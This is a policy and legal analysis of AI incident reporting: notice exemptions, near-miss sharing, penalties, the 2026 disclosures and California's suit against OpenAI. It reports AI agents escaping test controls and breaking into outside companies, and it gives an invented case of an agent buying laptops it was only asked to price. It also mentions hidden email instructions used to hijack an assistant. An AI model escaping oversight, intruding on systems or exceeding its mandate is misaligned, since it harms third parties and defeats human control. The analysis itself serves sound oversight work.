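Data breach laws are the best source of evidence on whether such notices work. American states adopted these laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, could compare changes in identity theft between states that had adopted a law and states that had not. Using Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

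That is a real but modest effect, and the estimate does not distinguish between two possible explanations. People may have protected themselves after a notice, or companies may have improved their security to avoid having to send one.

People who are told of a data breach seem to take a protective step fairly often when the notice offers an easy one, but few stop dealing with the company. In *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (2016), Ablon, Heaton and colleagues at the research institute RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults. About 26% remembered receiving a breach notice in the previous year, and 44% of those people had already known about the breach. When companies offered free credit monitoring, 62% accepted. Only 11% stopped dealing with the company.

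Many people never learn of a breach, or forget it. For *"Now I'm a bit angry"* (2021), Mayer, Zou and colleagues told 413 people in the United States about breaches that had exposed their email addresses or other data. The participants had been unaware of 74% of them. The study relied on participants' memories, so it cannot show how many had received a notice and ignored it.

The 6.1% figure is a poor guide to how many AI injuries a notice would prevent. After a data breach, the victim often has time to cancel a card or freeze a credit file before a thief uses the data. An emergency caller has no such chance, because the harm is done before anyone could send a letter. The comparison is better for business customers, which can switch off a faulty product while it still endangers other people. A single message to a call centre might protect thousands of callers without any of them having to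 read it.

The effect on companies may carry over more easily. A developer that has to admit a bad update to all its customers has a reason to test the next one properly. This is plausible but untested. Comparing the American states will not show whether it is true, because none of the three AI laws requires user notices.

### Too many warnings, alarm and unrepaired flaws

AI systems often make mistakes, and people would start ignoring notices if they received one for each mistake. A company should therefore have to notify people individually only when they can still avoid serious harm or may have a claim. It can list smaller errors on a public page. In the emergency-call case, the call centre should write to the injured caller and the nine others who waited too long. It does not need to write to the remaining callers whose cases it checked, because they had no harmful delay.

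Alarm is a more serious concern here than for most products. If people who speak the dialect heard that the emergency service might misjudge their calls, some might hesitate to ring, or struggle to describe their symptoms in a second language. Callers also have no way to correct the ranking. It therefore makes sense to warn the call centres first and the public only once staff are sorting calls by hand, and to begin the public notice by telling people to keep calling. The centres can make the service safe within a few hours, before the notice worries anyone, so a delay of several months would mainly protect the companies' reputation.

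A notice can also alert attackers to a weakness they have not yet found. Suppose criminals can take over an AI assistant by hiding instructions in an email that it reads. The service provider can tell users to disconnect their email accounts without publishing the hidden instructions. Article 33 of the Model Law allows for this because it requires companies to disclose vulnerabilities "appropriately" and to support users in taking preventive measures.

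Sometimes even a vague warning would show attackers where to look. If the provider can repair the flaw within a day or two and has found no sign that anyone is exploiting it, the provider may reasonably finish the repair before warning users. Once attackers are exploiting the flaw, they have little to learn from a warning, and the provider should tell users to disconnect their accounts immediately.

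## When users need not be told because harm was prevented

The Model Law lets a service provider leave out the warning to users if it repairs a fault before anyone is hurt. A warning may seem pointless in that case, and data protection laws in China and the EU already contain similar exemptions. The provider usually judges for itself whether any of these exemptions applies, often before it knows all the facts.

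### What Article 34 allows

In DigiChina's translation of the 2023 Model Law, a service provider "may opt not to notify users" if it takes measures that "can effectively prevent actual harm to users". If the authority in charge of AI thinks harm could result, it can still order the provider to notify those affected.

The exemption removes only the duty to notify users. The provider must still report to the government, because that duty is in the preceding paragraph and the exemption does not mention it. This reading also fits the authority's power to order a notice, which would be of little use if the authority never learned of the incident. The provider must also still tell the developer.

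There is a small gap because the body that receives the report may not be the one that can order a notice. The report goes to "the government body with authority over the matter", which for a hospital product might be a health regulator. The power to order a notice belongs to the state body responsible for AI, which Article 12 calls the National AI Office. Article 34 does not require the body that receives the report to pass it to the Office.

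The test is loosely worded. "Can effectively prevent" describes what a measure is capable of, so a provider might claim the exemption for a filter that stops a harmful answer, even if some users read the answer before the filter was added. The word "actual" and the authority's power to step in suggest that the drafters meant a stricter test.

The word "users" is also imprecise. In the emergency-call case, the user is the call centre, while the injured person is a caller. Read literally, the exemption could let the first service provider say nothing to the call centre, because no user was harmed. The call centre could reply that facing the caller's claim for compensation is also a harm. It would be simpler to make the exemption depend on preventing harm to anyone.

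This text dates from 2023, and the current version may differ. The abstract of version 3.0, by Zhou and colleagues, mentions new "end-user rights clauses" but does not make clear whether the exemption remains.

### The exemptions already in force

The Model Law's exemption closely follows Article 57 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which has applied since November 2021. In DigiChina's translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), an organisation need not notify individuals if its measures can "effectively avoid harm" from a leak, distortion or loss of their information. The authority can still require a notice if it believes that "harm may have been created". The Chinese original does not specify a tense, so the phrase can also refer to possible future harm. That reading is preferable because a thief can keep a stolen file for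 years before using it.

Article 57 still requires a company to report to the authority when it need not tell individuals. *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）* (李, 黄 and 赵, 2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to handling data incidents, treats the authority report and the notice to individuals as separate steps, which a company should take alongside the technical repair. According to the guide, the four-hour limit for reporting larger cybersecurity incidents can shrink to one hour in finance. A company has 24 hours to tell the local police about a crime such as a break-in to its computers. It will therefore often have to report before it knows whether it has prevented harm, so the authority may already have the report when the company decides not to tell individuals.

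The GDPR has three exceptions to the duty to notify people of a high-risk data breach. Article 34(3), in GDPR.eu's *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, lists them:

1. The organisation had already protected the data so that outsiders cannot read it, for example by encrypting it.
2. The organisation has since taken measures which ensure that the high risk is "no longer likely to materialise".
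3. Individual notices would involve disproportionate effort. The organisation must then inform people just as effectively in another way, such as a public announcement.

The first two concern prevention, while the third only changes the form of the notice. Encryption protects people only while the key is safe. If someone obtains the key, or the encryption becomes vulnerable, the organisation must assess the breach again, according to lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary *Communication to Data Subjects (Article 34 GDPR)*.

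Unlike the Chinese rules, the GDPR sometimes also waives the report to the authority. An organisation need not report a breach if it can demonstrate that the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives an example in a summary of its guidelines (EDPB, 2025). A breach affected about two dozen customers and involved no sensitive data, and the company processing the data immediately alerted the organisation responsible for that data. Because of the steps taken afterwards, the organisation did not have to notify the authority or the customers, but it still had to document the breach.

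| | Model Law, Article 34 | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 57 | GDPR, Article 34(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Measures can effectively prevent actual harm to users | Measures can effectively avoid harm from the leak, distortion or loss | Later measures ensure that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise |
| Is the company exempt if a small risk of minor harm remains? | Probably not, on a literal reading | Probably not, on a literal reading | Yes |
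| Authority report | Still required | Still required | Still required, unless the breach is unlikely to create any risk |
| Can the authority order a notice? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests can lead to different results on the same facts. Suppose a company emails a list of customers' addresses to the wrong firm, which confirms that it has deleted the list. A few customers might still get unwanted advertising. The company need not tell them under the GDPR, because this is not a high risk. The Chinese tests refer to harm of any size, so strictly speaking the company should tell them unless it can rule out even the advertising.

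The GDPR can be the stricter law when the possible harm is grave, because risk under the GDPR depends on the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood. Suppose there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that a thief still holds users' conversations about their mental health. The provider might say that its measures "can" prevent harm, but it would have more trouble showing that they "ensure" the high risk has gone.

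### The argument for saying nothing

The case for such an exemption rests on four premises:

1. Notice exists so that users can protect themselves.
2. Once the company has prevented the harm, users have nothing left to do.
3. Unnecessary notices have costs.
4. The company can reliably tell that it has prevented the harm.

Recital 86 of the GDPR, which Alston & Bird reproduce, supports the premise about self-protection, since it explains that people should hear of a breach so that they can take "the necessary precautions". But notices also help people claim redress and decide whether to keep using a service. If nobody was harmed, there is usually nothing to claim. Someone deciding whether to keep using an AI assistant, however, might well want to know that it almost sent their tax records to a stranger. One near miss reveals little about a service, though, and a public list of near misses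 would help more with that decision than a private message about each.

Users may still need to act after the provider repairs the fault. They may have copied a wrong answer into a work document, forwarded it to a relative or printed it out. The provider can correct its model and delete the answer from the chat history, but only the user can throw away the printout. In such a case the provider has not prevented the harm, so the exemption from telling users covers far fewer incidents than a provider might think on the day of the repair.

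Unnecessary notices cause problems for authorities as well as users. CIPL, a privacy think tank, cites an expert group's warning that some organisations report every security incident as soon as it might be a data breach, which overloads the authorities. The group also found that organisations tend to report cases that are probably below the reporting threshold, to avoid a fine for misjudging them. This evidence concerns reports to authorities rather than messages to users, for whom the main problem is that they stop paying attention. A company can reduce that problem without staying silent, for example by adding a line to a monthly service report for business customers instead of interrupting them with a separate message.

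The weakest premise is that the company can tell whether it has prevented harm. The company is judging its own case. It may lose customers if it notifies users, and silence has no consequences for it unless somebody finds out. The people best placed to object do not know there is anything to object to. The company can also be wrong in good faith, because the engineers who repaired a fault are likely to believe the repair worked.

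The EDPB urges organisations not to wait for a "detailed forensic examination" before assessing whether a breach is likely to create a risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. In its guidelines, the EDPB (2021) also explains that the risk cannot be fully assessed until the root cause is known. A company can therefore have enough information to warn people long before it can justify not telling them. A provider that wants to use the exemption on the first day will usually have to guess whether it applies.

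Some harm appears late. A criminal may wait months before using a stolen conversation for blackmail, and a slightly excessive dose of medicine may take weeks to damage the liver. Other harm never comes to the company's attention. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made a mistake, and a patient may not connect an illness with a chatbot's recommendation.

It is harder to show that harm was prevented when the incident involves an AI system than when it involves stolen files. With good access logs, a company may be able to show that nobody opened a stolen file. A chatbot's logs show what the user read, but not whether the user acted on it, for example by taking tablets.

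### Checks on the company's judgement

The authority's power to order a notice is the most important safeguard, and the Model Law strengthens it by still requiring providers to report to the authority. But the provider does not have to include evidence that it prevented harm, or even mention that it has not told users, so an official could easily assume that it has. The provider should therefore have to state in the report whether it has told users and, if not, why it thinks they are safe. Article 34 also sets no deadline for the authority's decision, and an order issued two months later may come too late to protect anyone.

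Records make it possible to review a decision not to tell users. The GDPR requires them even for breaches that nobody has to report. The Model Law requires companies to keep records for tracing faults, but Article 34 does not expressly require them to record why they did not tell users. A useful record would contain the access logs, the affected outputs, the tests of the repair, and the name of the person who decided. It should also set a date for reviewing the decision, in case harm appears late.

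A record is still the company's own account, so some cases need an outside check. None of the three laws requires one before a company uses the exemption. A check would be excessive for a minor fault, but reasonable if the incident could have killed someone or exposed intimate conversations. An independent reviewer could rerun the affected calls or read a sample of the chats. Under Article 34(4) of the GDPR, the authority can decide that one of the exceptions applies, so a company in doubt could ask it to do so.

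These checks work only if the rule also specifies what happens when the evidence is missing, which the Model Law does not do. Since the provider holds the logs and benefits from the exemption, it should have to show that it prevented harm, and notify users if it cannot.

### Four cases

The following invented incidents test the exemption as if the 2023 Model Law were in force.

The first service provider switches its emergency-call product to the updated model at midnight. At four in the morning, a scheduled test shows that the product would rank urgent calls in one dialect too low, and the provider returns to the earlier model. The call centre received 61 calls in those four hours. The provider runs them all through both versions and gets the same rankings, because none of the callers spoke the dialect.

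The exemption fits this case well. The number of calls is small, anyone with the recordings can repeat the check, and nobody acted on a wrong ranking. The call centre does not need to do anything. The provider must still report to the government and tell the developer, because the second service provider may be using the same update. If the provider had found the fault before switching, it would have been only a defect, and Article 34 would not have required a notice to users.

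A software error lets chatbot users open other users' conversations, and the provider closes the leak after 50 minutes. This prevents further exposure but does not protect conversations that strangers have already read or copied. Encryption does not protect them either, because the service decrypted the chats before displaying them.

Whether the provider should notify users therefore depends on the access logs. If they are complete and show that nobody opened another person's chat, the provider has a good case for not notifying users under all three laws. If they show that strangers opened 200 conversations, the provider should notify the people who wrote them. If the logs are incomplete, it should assume that strangers read the chats. China's Personal Information Protection Law is particularly clear on this point, since the duty to notify also covers a leak that "might have occurred". The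 EDPB's example of the two dozen customers does little to help the provider, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages.

**Harmful medical advice that users have already read.** For two days, a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller to 300 people. The provider then corrects the model, which protects anyone who asks later, but some of the 300 may still take the dangerous dose unless they learn of the mistake.

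The provider can't rely on the absence of complaints, since someone who has not yet taken the tablets has no reason to complain. It must notify all 300 users immediately, because it cannot tell the patients from those who may have asked out of curiosity. If the service has no user accounts, the best alternative is a prominent warning on its opening page. The two data protection laws do not apply, since no personal data leaked.

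A user asks an AI agent to compare prices for a laptop. The agent instead buys two laptops with the user's saved card. The provider notices within hours, cancels both orders and refunds the money the same day.

A refund repairs harm rather than preventing it, so the provider cannot rely on the exemption even if it refunded the full amount. It could have done so if it had blocked the orders before they reached the bank. While the money was gone, the user's rent payment may have failed or the bank may have charged a fee, and the provider cannot tell whether either happened. The user may also dispute the charges with the bank without knowing about the refund, and has to decide whether the agent should keep access to the card. The provider should send a notice that explains both transactions and asks about any further costs.

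### An exemption is different from having no duty

A company that prevents harm may have less to do under both the Model Law's exemption and laws that require a report only when harm occurs, such as most of SB 53 or Article 73 of the EU AI Act. The Model Law starts with a duty to act and report and then removes one part of it, whereas under a definition based on harm, the event never becomes reportable. In its draft guidance, the European Commission notes that the AI Act has no reporting obligations for "incidents" that are not serious.

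Under the Model Law, the government and the developer learn of the fault that the provider caught at four in the morning, and the government can overrule the decision not to tell the call centre. Under Article 73 or SB 53, the provider reports the fault to nobody, so officials do not know about it and cannot check whether all 61 calls were ranked correctly.

One advantage of the EU rules is that, once Article 20 of the AI Act applies, a provider that corrects a non-compliant high-risk system must inform its deployers whether or not anyone was harmed. The call centre might therefore learn of the fault only under the EU rules, though those rules, unlike the Model Law, would not necessarily require the provider to tell the authority.

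### Why authorities may need to hear of near misses

Users can do little with the news of a fault that no longer affects them, but an authority can look for the same fault elsewhere and ask what prevented the harm. In the emergency-call case, a scheduled test found the fault, and the same test will probably find the next one. If an engineer who happened to speak the dialect had noticed it instead, callers would have been just as safe, but only by luck. If a company has to report only harm, it can rely on such luck for years without anyone outside noticing.

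*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical fields, counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. It lists several uses for incident information, including discovering new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance. Near misses are especially useful for evaluating safety measures because they include cases where a measure worked, which an authority would miss if it received reports only of injuries.

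A company may be reluctant to tell a regulator about a mistake that hurt nobody. It could instead share near misses in confidence with a body that cannot punish anyone. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a draft plan of this kind for AI, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The plan comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, which had suffered the July break-in, helped to write it.

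Under the proposal, organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would then:

- notify affected organisations;
- examine the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, the tools it can use, the monitoring and the people operating it;
- look for failures that recur across companies;
- publish guidance and, where appropriate, tests and detection rules that others can reuse.

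The draft calls for independent governance, so that no single vendor controls the findings. Members would have deadlines for sharing information, such as 72 hours to notify customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

If the first service provider reported the dialect fault through SAFE, the second, which uses the same model, might get a warning that the EU AI Act does not clearly require. SAFE might not accept the report, because the proposal is mainly about security and a model that misjudges a dialect has not been attacked. However, the Linux Foundation also refers more broadly to "AI operational failures". The promised notices are for organisations, so an individual chatbot user would still depend on the service provider to tell them.

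The Linux Foundation cites NASA's voluntary, confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. Pilots have an additional reason to use it because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. SAFE has no formal safe harbour of this kind for companies that disclose damaging details, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The alliance is relying instead on the existing habit of sharing threat information in cybersecurity. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback".

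Even if companies take part, SAFE cannot replace a report to an authority. It could not order a company to warn its users or withdraw a product, and the proposal does not change existing legal duties. A sensible rule would require a short, confidential report to the authority when a near miss could have killed or seriously injured someone, and leave the many smaller ones to an exchange like SAFE. The provider in the emergency-call case would then have to report the fault it caught, even though it need not alert the call centre.

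## Enforcement and whether companies report

A company usually learns of an incident before any official does, and sometimes nobody else ever finds out. How well reporting duties work therefore depends on how companies that stay silent fare compared with those that report.

### Penalties and powers

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large frontier developer fails to report a critical safety incident, breaks its own risk plan or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not cover them.

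A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one missed report is less than 0.2% of that. From January 2027, the maximum penalty under New York's RAISE Act will be $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million each time after that.

The EU can impose much larger fines. Article 99 of the AI Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a provider that fails to correct a non-compliant high-risk system or a deployer that fails to suspend a dangerous one. For small companies, the lower figure applies. Article 99 does not list the duty to report serious incidents (Article 73), so the fine for a missed report will depend largely on national law. An authority might also treat the missed report as a failure of the provider's quality management system, which must include a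 procedure for reporting serious incidents.

For general-purpose models, the Commission imposes the fines, again up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model with the help of independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer for refusing information or access. These powers allow the Commission to ask about an event that the developer never reported.

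| Rules | Who enforces them | Maximum penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General, in court | $1 million per violation | No publicly known penalty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney General, in court | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover for failing to correct or suspend; national law for a missed report | None, since the main duties are postponed |
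| AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but no publicly known fine |

### Why a company may stay silent

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in legal fees, settlements and lost business. If the developer stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the incident comes out anyway, in which case the developer pays the same $20 million plus a penalty for not reporting. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the penalty exceeds $80 million. With a penalty of $1 million, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 95%.

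The figures are invented, and real companies weigh other things too. Some managers would report because they think it is right, and a company can lose customers, staff and the goodwill of legislators over a cover-up. But the calculation shows why a larger fine is only one possible remedy. A law can also reduce what a company loses by reporting, or make concealment more likely to fail.

When several companies must report an incident, each has less to gain by keeping quiet. In the emergency-call case under EU rules, the call centre must inform both the first service provider and the authority, so the service provider gains little by staying silent. Under the American state laws, only the frontier developer has to report, and it may be the only company that knows about the incident.

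Disclosing an incident can quickly attract investigators. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two weeks later, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird directed the company to preserve all materials related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI under Alabama's deceptive trade practices law.

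OpenAI probably could not have avoided this by staying silent, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI. Companies have a stronger incentive to hide incidents that have no outside victim.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

No AI law in force in 2026 required a developer to tell the public about an incident. Every public disclosure below was therefore voluntary under AI law, though some of the events may also have required a confidential report.

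OpenAI published six cases of concerning model behaviour in September. By the end of the month it had also sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI sent them when a model had bypassed an organisation's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service.

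Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it in any of the four cases. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

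| Disclosure | Was it voluntary? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: the Hugging Face breach | The public statement was. California required no report, and experts disagree about whether EU law did |
| OpenAI, September: the takeover of the German wiki | The public confirmation was. OpenAI also filed a report with the Commission, and it is unclear whether it had to |
| OpenAI, September: six cases of concerning behaviour | Publication was. A duty to report any of them to an authority would depend on the case |
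| OpenAI, September: notices to 100 organisations | Apparently. The AI laws in force did not expressly require them |
| Anthropic, July to September: four break-ins | Publication was. SB 53 probably required no report, since nobody is known to have been injured and Anthropic found no concealment |
| Meta, August, and Google, September: break-ins during tests | Public confirmation was. Article 55 may have required confidential reports to the AI Office |

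Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Once one company has admitted to such an incident, a second admission is less damaging, and customers may start asking every developer whether it has looked for similar ones. Break-ins at other organisations are also the incidents that outsiders are most likely to discover, so disclosing them is weak evidence that companies disclose incidents nobody else could find.

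### California's case against OpenAI

The state had concluded that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, so there was no missed report to penalise, and Attorney General Rob Bonta used other laws. He announced a formal investigation into the breach in September 2026, and on 30 September his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. The office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

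On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it removed safeguards and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that the Hugging Face breach was foreseeable and that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

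According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). "Loss of control" has its everyday meaning here, so these events were not necessarily critical safety incidents under SB 53.

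The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. It alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

#### Why the case rests on older laws

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can challenge misleading assurances about safety even if no AI law required OpenAI to report anything. A public nuisance is an interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. Because the usual remedy is an order to remove the danger, a nuisance claim suits a state that wants to change how OpenAI tests its models before somebody is injured. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes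 the same point in terms of cost, arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

California might also have been able to sue under SB 53, which penalises a large frontier developer that breaks its own risk plan. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. But SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. Under the older laws, the state can also ask the court to stop the alleged practices, make OpenAI return money it obtained improperly, and take away any profits from those practices.

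The older penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together. It could count more, since the alleged violations include misleading statements that reached many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising. The total was that high because the company had made so many deceptive statements about a medical implant.

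The nuisance claim is less certain. Courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to problems such as blocked roads and polluted water. California's courts have extended it to companies that promoted lead paint for homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to an opioid manufacturer. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company harms that company but not rights shared by the public. The state's best answer is that the break-ins affected several organisations and that similar ones could happen to almost any computer connected to the internet.

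#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta support his first point, but other companies' incidents do not show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or its public statements accurate.

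No court has ruled on the allegations. In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated the claim that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Other companies could draw opposite lessons from the case. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents became one of the main facts in the complaint, which is a reason to admit less. But the gap between that figure and the 27 incidents OpenAI had published is damaging, which is a reason to disclose more and earlier. The second lesson is more persuasive if companies expect a subpoena, and few have had one.

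### Limits on using a report against the company

Lawmakers can encourage companies to report incidents by limiting how others can use the reports. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a US federal law, bars regulators from bringing enforcement actions based on information they obtained solely through a company's report. It also keeps the report itself out of evidence in court. Regulators and injured people can still use the same facts if they learn them another way.

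SB 53 has no comparable protection. In the EU, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but an authority can still act on the facts. China's measures on cybersecurity incidents let the authorities reduce or waive punishment for a network operator that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time.

Such protection could leave injured people worse off if it covered too much. In the emergency-call case, a sensible rule would keep the service provider's report of 10 March out of court but let the caller obtain the recording, the ranking and the logs. The provider should also lose the protection if it reports late without good reason or leaves out facts it knows, so that it can't protect itself by filing a vague report.

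### Protection for whistleblowers

Concealment is riskier for a company when its employees can safely speak to an authority. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the reporting employee monthly on their response, and give their directors a quarterly summary.

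This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who sees a problem may not be covered. Many loss-of-control events would also fall short of a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells the government about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. Neither law clearly protects someone who reports a worrying but lawful experiment that does not threaten catastrophe.

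The EU protects whistleblowers more broadly. Since 2 August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, including in some circumstances those who go public, for example when the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel. But to be protected, whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe the information concerns a breach, so protection is less certain where the Act's requirements are unclear.

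A dispute at OpenAI shows a difficulty that neither regime resolves. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety employees for what it described as mishandling sensitive information. Duball notes that one of them had been its contact with METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face breach. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the three dispute OpenAI's account, and that the company says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

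SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. An employee who reports an incident to METR may therefore have less protection than one who reports it to the Attorney General. Legislators could add evaluators that a company has invited in to the list. The company would still need to protect real secrets, perhaps by agreeing in advance on a secure way to share them.

### Complaints, audits and outside evaluators

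People outside a company can also reveal what it has not reported, for example through California's channel for reports from the public. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 89 lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about its developer. The second service provider in the emergency-call case could complain under Article 89, but only after discovering the fault.

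However, a government hotline will miss most complaints. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had a problem with a product. Of those who reported the problem, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. AI service providers therefore need their own complaint channels and should be required to pass serious complaints to the developer and the authority.

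An auditor, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, could compare a developer's internal record of incidents with the reports it has filed. OpenAI and other developers have agreed with the White House to independent audits, but these commitments are not binding, according to Duball. An audit would do most to improve reporting if the auditor saw the full internal record, because an auditor cannot find unreported incidents from the filings alone.

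Outside evaluators who work inside a company can look for incidents as they happen. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* explains that the company can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

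The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence and power. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, who work for an authority that can punish it. METR is a nonprofit with no such powers, and its access depends on Anthropic's agreement. It can still notice an incident and press the company to report it, which is useful because companies' own monitoring can fail. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

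### What other industries have learned

Most evidence on how to make companies report incidents comes from older industries. It suggests that mandatory reporting works best for clearly defined serious harm, and voluntary reporting for near misses and minor faults.

By one estimate in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's reporting system for medical products, because the law requires them to. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Aniket Kesari, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, possibly because companies became more careful.

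Kesari's study also shows that legal definitions affect whether companies report. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies in those states did not report breaches even when thieves had stolen the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Vague rules caused similar trouble in the car industry. When it was unclear which documents about safety defects manufacturers had to hand over, some denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified.

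SB 53's deception category, which leaves the developer to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, invites the same evasions.

Mandatory systems for serious harm miss most of what goes wrong, though. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Voluntary systems can collect reports of these less serious incidents. The best known, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received more than two million reports since 1975. The system protects pilots from most penalties and removes reporters' identities. NASA is also easier to trust because it has no power over airlines.

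American railways copied this system with much less success. NASA also runs the railway version, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. The system evidently needed willing companies as well as confidentiality and a trusted host.

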